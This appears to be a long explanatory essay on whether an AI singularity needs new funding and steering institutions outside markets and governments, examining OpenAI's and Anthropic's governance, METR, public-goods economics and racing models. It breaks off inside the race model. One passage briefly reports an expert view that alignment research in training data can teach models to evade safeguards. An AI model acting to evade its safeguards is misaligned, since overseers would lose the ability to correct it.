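# Whether a technological singularity requires new funding and institutional systems separate from markets and governments

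## The claim and the ideas behind it

The technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which progress driven by artificial intelligence (AI) becomes too fast for people to predict or control. Some writers who take the idea seriously argue that markets will not fund everything needed to get through such a period safely, and that existing governments will not cover the shortfall. They also argue that neither markets nor governments will steer the technology well, so people must build new institutions to provide the funding and do the steering. The claim draws on forecasts about machines that improve themselves and on the economics of goods that everyone wants but few will pay for, two literatures that developed separately.

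### The singularity and transformative AI

The statistician I. J. Good gave the first idea, the "intelligence explosion", its usual form in 1965. He argued that a machine that far outdid every human at every intellectual task could design a better machine, since designing machines is itself an intellectual task. That machine could then design a better one still, and so on. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

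The intelligence-explosion argument depends on r, the average number of further improvements of the same size that each improvement makes possible. Starting from one improvement, the total is 1 + r + r² + r³ and so on. If r is one half, the total approaches two and progress dies out. If r is one or more, the total grows until an outside limit, such as the supply of chips or the laws of physics, stops it. Most sceptics in effect expect r to be low, because they think each advance makes the next one harder. In a 2017 email survey of machine-learning researchers, 29% of respondents thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

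Nine years later, some leaders of frontier labs (the companies that develop the most capable AI models) describe the singularity as already happening. Sam Altman of OpenAI did so in July 2026, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun that year. Altman described a steep curve with no single tipping point, which is milder than the word's earlier meaning.

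The usual source for the older meaning is the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who argued in *Technological Singularity* (1993) that people's models of the future will stop working once minds greater than human drive progress. He expected this to happen between 2005 and 2030 and did not think anyone could prevent it. He argued that work would continue even if every government understood and feared the threat, because each advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, and a ban would only determine who succeeds first.

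That argument also applies to institutions outside government. If rivalry keeps even frightened states from stopping a singularity, a charity with a budget but no police is unlikely to do better. Vinge allowed only that people can still set the initial conditions, so an institution meant for a singularity in this strict sense has to do its work beforehand.

Much of the writing on AI governance uses a weaker idea. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the term "transformative AI" when Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, was about to make the risks of AI a priority. Transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky also gave a more detailed test, which a technology passes by meeting any one of these conditions:

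- AI systems could do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- AI systems could do, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of world wages.
- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

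None of these requires a machine that redesigns itself or is good at everything, and the transition doesn't have to be unpredictable. Transformative AI could arrive and spread without a singularity, though a singularity would almost certainly involve it.

The term "transformative AI" has become less precise as its use has spread. In *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) found that some writers used it for changes on the scale of electricity, some for changes on the scale of the industrial revolution, and some for what AI was already doing to business. They proposed calling changes on the scale of the industrial revolution "radically transformative". They took irreversibility to be common to all serious uses of the term. Their example is the QWERTY keyboard, which was patented for typewriters in 1878, is widely thought inferior, and is now almost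 impossible to replace. If AI locks societies into paths in the same way, institutions set up late may have little left to decide.

The need for new institutions is harder to show if a singularity would unfold slowly. The industrial revolution took generations, and factory inspectors, trade unions and mass suffrage developed alongside it, so someone who expects a change of that size over several decades can hope that institutions will adapt again. If the change is expected within a few years, there is much more reason to doubt that existing institutions will adapt in time, but also less time to build new ones.

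### Public goods, and the difference between funding and steering

The economic half of the claim rests on three textbook ideas. A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop anyone from using. A street lamp, for example, lights the pavement for everyone who walks by, whether or not they helped pay for it. Public goods invite free riding, which means benefiting from a public good while leaving others to pay for it. A resident who doesn't contribute to clearing snow from a shared lane but still drives on it is a free rider. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to a transaction. When a bar plays loud music for its customers until three in the morning, the neighbours who cannot sleep bear a cost that the bar's prices do not include.

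AI offers examples of each. A published method for keeping powerful systems under control helps every lab, including those that paid nothing towards it, and an accident with a released model can hurt people who never bought anything from its maker. Economists' standard answer to such problems is the state, which can tax everyone so that nobody benefits without paying, and can fine or forbid whatever harms third parties. Anyone who wants a third kind of institution, separate from markets and governments, has to explain why the state fails to solve these problems in the case of AI.

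The claim concerns both funding, which means paying for work, and steering, which means deciding which AI to build, how fast, and under what conditions. A rich foundation can pay a hundred researchers to study dangerous behaviour in AI systems and still have no way to make a company delay a release, while a regulator can order the delay without paying any researchers. So gaps in funding and steering may need quite different remedies, even if the same people point to both.

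### From a donor-funded institute to the Collective Intelligence Project

The first people to build an institution for the singularity wanted it to happen sooner. They belonged to the singularitarian movement, which held that a singularity was possible and worth working for. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed a nonprofit that would create a self-improving AI by 2010, preferably by 2005, before nanotechnology weapons could wipe out humanity.

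Yudkowsky rejected venture capital. Building a startup would take years that the plan did not allow for. Investors would probably insist on keeping the code proprietary, which would mean ten paid developers instead of the one paid developer and thousand volunteers that an open project could have. Yudkowsky also did not expect any investor to accept a project whose aim was not profit, whatever the likely return. The money would instead come from private foundations at first and later from Silicon Valley millionaires. Up to about $1 million would pay for one or two projects, about $10 million would pay for full-time teams, and somewhere between $100 million and $1 billion should be enough to complete the plan. Yudkowsky said that even the orders of magnitude were guesses.

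In the plan, Yudkowsky feared that governments would interfere, and discussed moving the project abroad or underground if they did. The modern complaint about governments is nearly the opposite. The plan left decisions about the AI's design to the engineers who understood it best, not to the institute's own board, a vote or the state. It also contains an early observation about how funders influence an institute's work. Foundations mostly pay for particular projects, so an institute that depends on their grants drifts towards the projects they like, whereas an individual's unrestricted gift leaves it free to choose.

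The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), opened in July 2000. Within eight months, Yudkowsky had begun to worry that high intelligence would not make an AI benevolent, and he turned from how to build powerful AI to how to make it friendly. The forecast about rich technologists held up well. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* reports 4,488 donors since 2000 and lists ten that have each given at least $500,000. The ten include PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel's foundation, Skype developer Jaan Tallinn, and at least four cryptocurrency investors or developers. The oldest institution of this kind is therefore legally separate from the market but funded largely by fortunes made in it.

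In 2023, Siddarth, Huang and Wang launched the Collective Intelligence Project with a whitepaper that made a version of the claim with a much larger role for the public. The founders use "collective intelligence" to mean the ways a group sets priorities and carries them out, including markets and national democracies. They argue that both are failing, since markets reduce complicated values to price and profit, and democracies have made little progress even with social media platforms that are decades old. In their view, people can change these systems because people made them.

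The whitepaper centres on what the founders call the transformative technology trilemma, a conflict between progress (advancing what technology can do), participation (public input and self-determination) and safety (avoiding disproportionate risks). Rival camps each assume they must give up one of the three, and each assumption leads to a different kind of failure.

| Failure mode | Gives up | In favour of | What it looks like | What goes wrong |
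|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalist acceleration | Safety | Progress | Investor-funded startups race to grow; the public takes part as consumers and investors | Risks multiply, for instance when a startup edits pathogens; little public oversight |
| Authoritarian technocracy | Participation | Safety | A few trusted entities control the technology, with mass surveillance at the extreme | Illegitimacy, loss of rights, the known failures of central planning |
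| Shared stagnation | Progress | Participation | Regulation, antitrust action, calls to halt investment | Too little investment in things people need, such as nuclear power or new medicines |

The trilemma describes recognisable positions in the debate about AI, but it is a looser argument than its name suggests. The founders illustrate each failure mode without counting how often societies fall into it. They also think a fourth path can combine all the aims, so they do not regard the trade-off as a law. Their idea of a transformative technology is much broader than Karnofsky's and includes birth control, air travel and the Internet. The argument, if it works, therefore does not depend on a singularity. That makes it easier to accept, but it also raises the question of why AI needs something different when the world absorbed air travel through companies and regulators.

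The founders call the startup funded by venture capital the "default container" for such technology. They grant that this form suits businesses that need few assets, grow fast and answer to few people, but argue that it is dangerous for infrastructure on which a society depends. They also think it is dangerous as the default way to distribute returns if AI makes those returns enormous. They call for hybrid funding that mixes philanthropic, public and private money, to add to the existing options of nonprofit, startup and academic project. Their first pilot was to be a "CI Corporation", a company whose investors accept a cap on their returns.

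A company with capped returns still has investors, and hybrid funding still includes government money. The whitepaper therefore supports the view that present institutions are badly structured more than it supports building entirely separate ones.

The project's later work goes further in that direction. According to *2024*, the Collective Intelligence Project's review of that year, its staff set up two teams inside the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the AI Security Institute. They had already worked with Anthropic to bring public input into training its models, and Taiwan's digital ministry used their methods for a national assembly on information integrity. They also began Global Dialogues, a recurring global survey about AI. In the pilot, they asked 1,200 people in 68 countries forty questions, at between a tenth and a hundredth of the cost of older methods; an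 in-person deliberative poll costs $1 million to $2 million. More than three quarters said they would give up significant benefits, including health advances, to keep any single actor from dominating AI. Respondents didn't have to give up anything to say this, so the figure is better evidence of what people fear than of what they would sacrifice.

The dialogues had reached more than 6,000 people in 70 countries by the 2025 report, according to the notice for a seminar by Faisal Lalani, head of global partnerships at the Collective Intelligence Project. The project's staff have also been building Weval, an open platform where communities write their own tests of AI models. Their reason, given in the project's *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals*, is that clever people in a few places cannot write tests for every use.

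None of this is a new source of money for AI development, and the 2024 review does not mention the CI Corporation. It describes an essay, written with Glen Weyl and Anne-Marie Slaughter, that argues for transforming existing institutions rather than leaving them. But the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, which looks back on 2025, repeats the founding complaint, saying that oversight exists in principle while "usable leverage remains limited". By the project's own account, three years of advising labs and governments had not given the public much influence over either.

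### The argument in premises

No single author states the whole argument for new institutions. Pieced together from several, it runs as follows.

1. For the transition (the years in which transformative AI is developed and spreads) to go well, someone must supply certain goods and make certain decisions.
2. Markets will not supply them.
3. Governments will not supply them in time, or will not supply them well.
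4. Independent institutions, meaning bodies neither run for profit nor part of a government, could supply them.
5. The independent institutions that already exist are not enough.
6. So a good transition requires new ones.

Vinge's remark about initial conditions is a weak version of the first premise. The second appears in Yudkowsky's argument against venture capital and in the whitepaper's argument against startups. Supporters give at least three different reasons for the third, and these are hard to reconcile. Vinge thought governments were too weak to stop the race, Yudkowsky thought they were liable to meddle, and the founders of the Collective Intelligence Project think they are slow and poor at finding out what people want. A new institution that fixed one of these faults could easily have another.

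The fourth premise has some support from ordinary economics. In a model that goes back to the economist Burton Weisbrod, a government supplies roughly as much of a public good as the median voter wants, and citizens who want more pay nonprofits to provide the rest. The model explains why charities exist, but it does not show that they can work on the scale of a technology that remakes the economy. It also covers only funding, not whether a nonprofit would have the authority to tell a company to stop.

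The claim combines two arguments, one about money and one about control, and a reader may accept either without the other. The claim also requires that markets and governments would be inadequate even if they were reformed. If a new tax or regulator would be enough, separate systems are not required, however badly the present arrangements perform.

### Who pays for frontier AI

Private funding for AI exceeded government funding well before the current boom. In 2016 Karnofsky quoted a prominent AI researcher's estimate that industry had probably invested more in AI over the previous five years than governments had since the field began in the 1950s. OpenAI's funders had by then committed $1 billion, the top of the range that Yudkowsky had once thought would be enough to reach a singularity. As costs kept rising, it became less clear that private investors could keep covering them. Parker,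 Miller and Levaunt (2025), in *Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development?*, a study for the research organisation RAND, described a split between people who wanted governments to pool national and global resources for AI and people who thought the private sector could raise enough money.

As of December 2026, the private sector still pays to train frontier models, and no independent institution does. The strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic and OpenAI, both for-profit companies with a public purpose written into their charters, rely on investors and paying customers, and Google can also draw on profits from its older businesses. Governments and donors fund smaller related work, such as testing at the UK institute and safety research at places like MIRI.

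## What "separate" and "require" mean

Some companies that train frontier models are not controlled by their investors alone. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of OpenAI's business, and a trust with no financial stake in Anthropic elects most of Anthropic's board. Anyone who says the transition requires new institutions separate from markets and governments has to decide whether bodies like these already qualify. They also have to say how much worse things would go without new ones, since people use "require" for anything from strict necessity to something merely helpful.

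### Four tests of separateness

*Beyond Public and Private* (Siddarth, Prewitt and Weyl) argues that public and private provision lie on a spectrum, and that a good's place on it depends partly on how people fund and govern it. A hiking trail, for example, is open to everyone unless someone fences and guards it. Institutions also vary by degree, and one institution can be close to the market in some respects and far from it in others. Four tests cover the respects that matter here.

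1. Money: does the body's money come from somewhere other than investors, customers and taxpayers?
2. Appointment: does someone other than a company's owners or a government appoint and remove the people in charge?
3. Purpose: does the law oblige the body to pursue a public purpose?
4. Enforcement: can the body carry out its decisions without special state powers, such as the power to fine, license or forbid?

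The enforcement test includes the word "special" because every private body relies on the state to some extent. A body can use ordinary property, contract and company law and still pass. For example, if Anthropic's board refused to seat a director whom the trust had elected, the trustees would have to go to court. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts this kind of reliance as a strength. His *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes leaving the most advanced AI to government-regulated companies open to investors anywhere, partly because established property law may hold up better than a scheme invented for AI.

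| Body | Money | Appointment | Purpose | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Fails: its wealth is mostly a stake of about 26% in OpenAI's business | Passes, though most of its directors also sit on the company's board | Passes: charity law binds it | Passes, within OpenAI |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Doubtful: it has no fortune of its own and oversees a company that lives on investors and customers | Passes: trustees elect their successors | Passes: it exists to serve Anthropic's public purpose | Passes, within Anthropic |
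| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Fails: it holds Anthropic shares | Fails: Anthropic owns it | Fails so far: it has only the company's pledges | Passes: it only gives money away |
| METR | Passes: donors pay for it | Passes: it has its own board | Passes: charity law binds it | Passes: it tests by agreement and publishes |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fails: taxpayers pay for it | Fails: it answers to ministers | Fails: ministers can change its remit | Passes: it tests by agreement |
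| CERN | Fails: member states pay for it | Fails: member states' delegates appoint its head | Passes: a treaty fixes its purpose | Passes: it runs only its own laboratory |

METR, an American nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do, is the only one of the six to pass every test. Watney, in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, an essay on joining Coefficient Giving as head of public policy, presents it as an institution that works entirely outside government. But METR has very little power, because its staff can examine an unreleased model only if the company lets them, and they can publish alarming findings but cannot stop the release. The British government set up its own institute without the power to block a release either. Although METR and the institute differ on three of the four tests, they would therefore be in much the same position in a dispute with a lab.

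CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, is independent of any single government but not of governments in general. Its member states fund it roughly in proportion to their national incomes. Its founding convention limits it to open, non-military research, and no member can change that limit alone.

All six bodies pass the enforcement test, but only because none of them tries to impose a decision on a company that has not accepted its authority. The OpenAI Foundation can restrain OpenAI but not Anthropic. To slow down the whole industry, an institution would need either every company's consent or a state's backing, so its enforcement could hardly be separate from governments.

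An institution's independence depends mostly on who appoints its leaders and whether the law binds it to a public purpose. If a company or a minister can replace the people in charge, the institution is an arm of that company or ministry, wherever its money comes from. If the law does not bind it to a public purpose, its leaders can turn it into an ordinary business. The source of the money matters less. Technology fortunes paid for MIRI, but it is not a company. By this standard the OpenAI Foundation, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and METR are independent, at least on paper, and the other three are not.

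### OpenAI and the end of capped profit

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The subsidiary capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for those in the first round, and anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit. A cap that high would have mattered only if AI had made OpenAI enormously valuable.

OpenAI replaced this arrangement in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, and every shareholder now owns the same kind of ordinary stock. When the deal closed, the Foundation held 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. McKay's *OpenAI Completes Restructuring* describes the result as nonprofit "control", with the word in quotation marks, and unlimited returns for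 investors.

The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later at a set price. The warrant will give it a significant extra stake if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, in 2040. If OpenAI's value soars well before then, the Foundation will gain about a quarter of each extra dollar, or less if new share issues dilute its stake. Under the old arrangement, the nonprofit would have gained all of it once investors had reached their caps. The change therefore costs the nonprofit the most in the scenario that people who expect a singularity have in mind.

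The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through special voting rights rather than its 26% stake. These rights let it appoint every director of the company and replace any of them at any time. But when the deal closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including chief executive Sam Altman, were also to sit on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and attends the company's board without a vote. A second Foundation director was to leave the company's board within a year. Most of the people who can dismiss the company's directors are therefore company directors themselves. OpenAI said the overlap was meant to avoid fragmented governance.

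In 2025, OpenAI yielded to investors on the part of its design that would have cost them money. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal lifted long-standing restrictions on raising capital, and OpenAI says the new structure helps it raise money. The nonprofit kept its power over the board after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states.

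The attorneys general may matter more than the wording of the mission. OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring. Fried, a commentator, told Fortune (2026) that this mattered little, because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to concentrate on safety and security, and the Foundation keeps a veto on those matters. Fried was more worried that OpenAI, which plans to go public, might ask the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 terms if its structure kept the share price down. The article compares OpenAI to Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker that kept an independent board to protect its social mission when Unilever bought it in 2000, and later fought its owner in court.

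The Foundation thus passes the purpose test largely because two state governments hold it to its purpose, which complicates its use as a model of an institution separate from government.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October so that it could sell shares to the public, this status requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

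A duty to balance leaves directors a lot of discretion, and outsiders can do little to enforce it. Bostrom suggests that foreign governments could sue a public benefit corporation that neglected its mission. Delaware law gives that right only to shareholders with enough stock, so a government would have to buy that much stock before it could sue.

Anthropic responded by adding a second body, a trust whose trustees can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, calls this the company's main innovation. The Trust has five seats, for people with no financial interest in Anthropic. Its power over the board comes from a single "Class T" share, which earns nothing.

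The seven co-founders share a single "Class F" share, which also earns nothing. It carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors, so public shareholders can never outvote founders who agree with one another. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes split the same way as the public's shares, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

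The Trust's influence depends on a board majority, which it can lose when a seat is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), posted on LessWrong shortly before Anthropic filed the S-1, described a board of seven directors, four of whom the Trust appoints. One of those four seats had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

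Critics have also asked whether anyone could overrule the Trust. An early essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that shareholders could apparently override or abolish it, on terms that Anthropic had not published. Loops found no such provision in the company's certificate of incorporation and inferred that, if one exists, it must be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished on 7 October 2026. Three weeks later, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, the Trust protects the mission better from outside investors than from the people who run the company.

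Accounts of the Trust's everyday power differ. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German-language version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to the S-1, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Both can be true if the Trust acts through the directors it picks. The company must also notify the Trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gives the trustees time to lobby those directors.

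In October 2026, the trustees were a global-health executive, the head of a national-security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist, and one seat was vacant. Mowshowitz thought this looked more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

Investors can put pressure on Anthropic even though they have few votes. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. If Anthropic needs the next payment, it has a reason to chase sales whoever sits on its board. Competition adds to this pressure. As Mowshowitz reads the S-1, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. It will also not slow down at the frontier unless the rest of the industry does.

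The two companies' missions have survived dependence on investors only in a limited sense. Both companies still have a public purpose in their charters and a body outside the shareholders that can change the board. OpenAI dropped its limit on profit. Anthropic has so far kept investors from voting, but its trustees cannot remove the need to raise money and keep up with competitors.

### Why Anthropic's fund is not a foundation

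The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund's legal position is quite different from the OpenAI Foundation's. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes the Fund as a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright. Anthropic plans to give the Fund 5% of the company's shares, and the board may add 2% for every 50% by which the company's value grows above a baseline. The shares carry no votes, so the Fund has no say in how Anthropic behaves.

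In *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) asked philanthropy specialists how an LLC differs from a foundation. The law requires a foundation to distribute at least 5% of the value of its endowment each year. A foundation with $10 billion would have to give away about $500 million a year, while an LLC with the same assets could give nothing for decades. An LLC also has to disclose less, whereas a private foundation must publish a tax return listing its grants and their recipients.

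In return, an LLC has more freedom, including to make payments to individuals that a charity could not. This matters if the aim is to help workers who lose their jobs to AI. Anthropic says it chose the form for this flexibility. The company also gives up some tax advantages, since it can claim a deduction only once shares reach a public charity. It has promised not to use the Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, but the legal form does not require this.

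Under American tax law, the 5% rule applies to private foundations but not to public charities, and either kind can call itself a foundation. The name "OpenAI Foundation" therefore does not show how much that body must spend each year.

### How strong a claim is "require"?

Let *p* be the chance of a good transition if people build the new institutions, and *q* the chance if they put the same effort into improving markets and governments instead. "A good transition requires new institutions" can then mean four things, illustrated here with made-up percentages.

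1. Impossible without them: *q* is zero.
2. Much less likely without them: *q* is far below *p*, say 20% against 60%.
3. Better with them: *p* is above *q*, even if only by 60% to 57%.
4. Needed only until governments catch up: *q* is far below *p* today, but the gap closes as governments gain staff, powers and knowledge.

One plausible way to get through a singularity without new institutions is enough to refute the claim that doing so is impossible. Bostrom's proposal is a candidate because it relies on companies, shareholders and government regulation, and he thinks present arrangements already roughly resemble it. He calls the model very imperfect, but a defender of the claim would have to show that it could not work at all.

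The claim that things would go better with new institutions is, by contrast, too weak. If *p* is even slightly above *q*, the institutions are worth building, but few people would say that a good transition requires them. "Much less likely without them" best fits how people ordinarily use the word, as when they say that surviving a serious operation requires a surgeon. This reading is also the hardest to support with evidence, because nobody can observe the same transition with and without a given institution.

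Watney comes close to the temporary version, asking whether people could build bodies like CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, faster outside government and "graft them onto the bureaucracy later". CAISI would need only about $84 million a year to do its job properly, and Watney blames the shortfall largely on inertia and a lack of political interest. A government can correct these faults, so they support a stopgap better than a permanent alternative to the state. Staff from the Collective Intelligence Project did something similar when they set up teams inside the British institute.

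A temporary system may still have to handle the whole transition, as it would if governments needed ten years to catch up and the transition took three. If the transition takes thirty years, the system needs a way to end, and its founders have to write that in at the start. Anthropic's share classes include both power that can lapse and power with no expiry date. The founders' special share lapses once fewer than three of them have remained in their joint company for 90 days, whereas the Trust's share does not expire. The lapse does not hand power to the market, because directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report.

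### A competent government and a market that prices every harm

If a government could pass and enforce a workable law within days, it could tax everyone to pay for safety research and halt a dangerous release the same week. There would be no case for a stopgap institution, because the government would have nothing to catch up on. Complaints about slow legislatures therefore support only institutions that a government this fast would make unnecessary.

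However, a faster government would still need to know what to do. Watney gives an example from AI safety. Two or three years ago, specialists generally wanted developers to include alignment research in training data so that models would learn what people wanted from them. The emerging view is that developers should leave it out, because it can teach a model to evade safeguards. A government that turned expert opinion into law within days would have required a practice it would now want to ban. It would need people who test such beliefs and are free to report that the official policy is wrong. It could employ them itself, but then ministers could dismiss them.

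An efficient government with powerful AI would also need oversight. Watney proposes giving Congress more capacity to oversee how the executive uses AI. That would be a check inside the state, where democracies already have courts and audit offices for similar work. Whether such checks are enough is an old constitutional question that a new charity would not settle. The stronger case for an outside body concerns people who have no vote. Bostrom points out that the United States has about 4.2% of the world's population. Even a perfectly competent American government would answer only to that 4.2%, though its decisions would affect everyone else.

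Suppose instead that market prices included every harm, so that a developer had to pay in advance for the expected damage from its model, including any small chance of catastrophe. Developers would hold back dangerous models because releasing them would cost too much, and they would spend far more on safety. Much of the need for steering would then disappear.

Even if AI labs had to pay for the harm they cause, they would still spend too little on research that helps everyone. Suppose a method for controlling AI costs $100 million to develop and, once published, would save each of five labs $30 million in charges for harm. The labs would save $150 million between them, so the work is worth doing, but no lab would pay for it alone. They could share the cost, although each would do best if the other four paid.

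Siddarth and colleagues identify a related problem with goods that are worth more when people provide them together. Suppose two teams each hold half of a discovery worth $100 million, and neither half is worth anything alone. Each team's half adds $100 million once the other is in place, so paying both teams what they add would cost $200 million, twice the discovery's value. Putting a price on harms would not solve this problem. Either an independent funder or a government could pay for the shared work in both examples.

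Prices would also give more weight to richer people. Poor people will usually accept less compensation for the same risk, so a developer could save money by putting the most dangerous work near poor communities. A body representing those communities would therefore still have a role.

The priced market also depends on an institution that is missing from the thought experiment. After an extinction no one would be left to sue, and no company owns enough to pay for a catastrophe afterwards, so someone has to set the charge and collect it beforehand. An independent institution could estimate the charge, but collecting it from every developer, including unwilling ones, would require the powers of a state.

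## Why markets may not pay for what the transition needs

Markets supply some of what a good transition needs, since frontier labs employ safety researchers and pay for safeguards, but they plausibly supply too little. Writers on AI policy often start from a similar idea. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), for example, gives regulators advice that assumes developers' incentives do not match the public interest. Economics offers two reasons to expect a shortfall. Companies spend too little on goods that their rivals can use for free, and companies in a race take risks that they would avoid if they had more time.

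### Samuelson's condition

In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson worked out how much of a public good people should buy. Someone buying bread should stop when the next loaf is worth less to them than it costs. A public good serves everyone at once, so what matters is the value of the next unit to each person, added up over everybody. Samuelson's condition is that spending should continue until this sum has fallen to the cost of the next unit:

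MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Here MB₁ is the marginal benefit to the first person (what one more unit is worth to them), n is the number of people, and MC is the marginal cost (what that unit costs).

Suppose a safety research project costs $100 million and its results are worth $30 million to each of ten labs. The project is worth $300 million to the labs together, but a lab that paid for it alone would lose $70 million, so no lab does. Further projects at the same price would usually be worth less, because researchers tend to tackle the most useful problems first. Say each lab values the second at $20 million, the third at $12 million and the fourth at $8 million. The totals are then $200 million, $120 million and $80 million, so the labs should fund the first three projects together, but acting separately they fund none.

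People outside the labs also benefit. If they valued the fourth project at $30 million in total, the sum would rise to $110 million and that project would be worth funding too.

The ten labs could split the cost of the first project at $10 million each, but each would gain even more if the other nine paid.

The exception is what the economist Mancur Olson called a "privileged group", in which one member gains so much from a good that it will pay for it whatever the others do. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to powerful states, and it also fits a dominant company. If the first project were worth $120 million to the largest lab, that lab would pay for it and the rest would benefit without paying. A concentrated industry may therefore fund more safety research than one with many small firms. Funding would still stop too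 early, because the largest lab would ignore what later projects were worth to everyone else.

### Which safety work is a public good?

Blomquist and colleagues classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether the owner can exclude people who do not pay. Both are true of private goods, such as oil. Owners of club goods, such as satellite networks, can exclude people, but one person's use does not leave less for others. Anyone can catch ocean fish, but each catch leaves fewer. People who do not pay can still use public goods, and their use does not leave less for others.

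AI safety as a whole looks like a public good, because nobody can exclude a country from the benefits of a world without AI catastrophes. Much of what people need to bring that about is not. Computing power, money and skilled researchers are all private goods, and a company can keep its methods secret. Applied to particular kinds of work, the classification gives roughly this:

| Work | Kind of good | What a lab gains by paying for it |
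|---|---|---|
| Published methods for controlling models | Public | Little that rivals do not also gain, apart from reputation |
| Shared tests and procedures for handling incidents | Public | Little, unless customers or regulators ask for them |
| Making a product reliable | Private | Sales |
| Filters that stop a lab's model from helping people make weapons | Mixed | Protection from scandal and lawsuits, though the public gains more |
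| Research that makes models both safer and more capable | Mixed | A better product, and so a reason to keep the method secret |

The last row covers several kinds of work. Blomquist and colleagues, who write of a "safety-capability paradox", think labs can separate some safety work, such as monitoring tools, testing procedures and shutdown mechanisms, from progress in capabilities. They think this is hard for much research on alignment (getting models to pursue the goals people intend) and on supervising systems whose output people cannot easily check. Labs have a commercial reason to pay for this second group but also a reason not to share the results, and a donor who pays for it may speed up the development of more powerful models. So the clearest gap in market funding is for safety work that improves no product and that anyone can copy.

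Labs' spending fits this pattern fairly well. Anthropic (2026) reports that in May 2025 it activated safeguards called ASL-3, aimed mainly at people with modest resources who might use its models to make chemical or biological weapons. It built filters for users' requests and the model's answers, and found the cost reasonable. These safeguards belong in the mixed row. Anthropic had also published the policy that required them, and rivals could copy it for free. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) counts eleven other companies that have now done so. Labs therefore supply some public goods, at least when these are cheap and help their reputation.

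How people's efforts combine also matters. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish "single best-shot" cases, where only the best effort counts, from "weakest link" cases, where the worst effort counts. If one team finds a way to prove mathematically that a system is safe, everyone can use the method, so a single rich donor could pay for all the work. But if one careless lab can cause a catastrophe, giving more money to nine careful labs does not help much. An independent funder can fill a best-shot gap with money alone, but fixing the weakest link requires influencing a lab that may not want to cooperate.

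### Why developers in a race cut corners

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

1. There are n teams. Chance gives each one a level of capability between 0 and µ, with every level equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the AI.
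4. The winner's AI works with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

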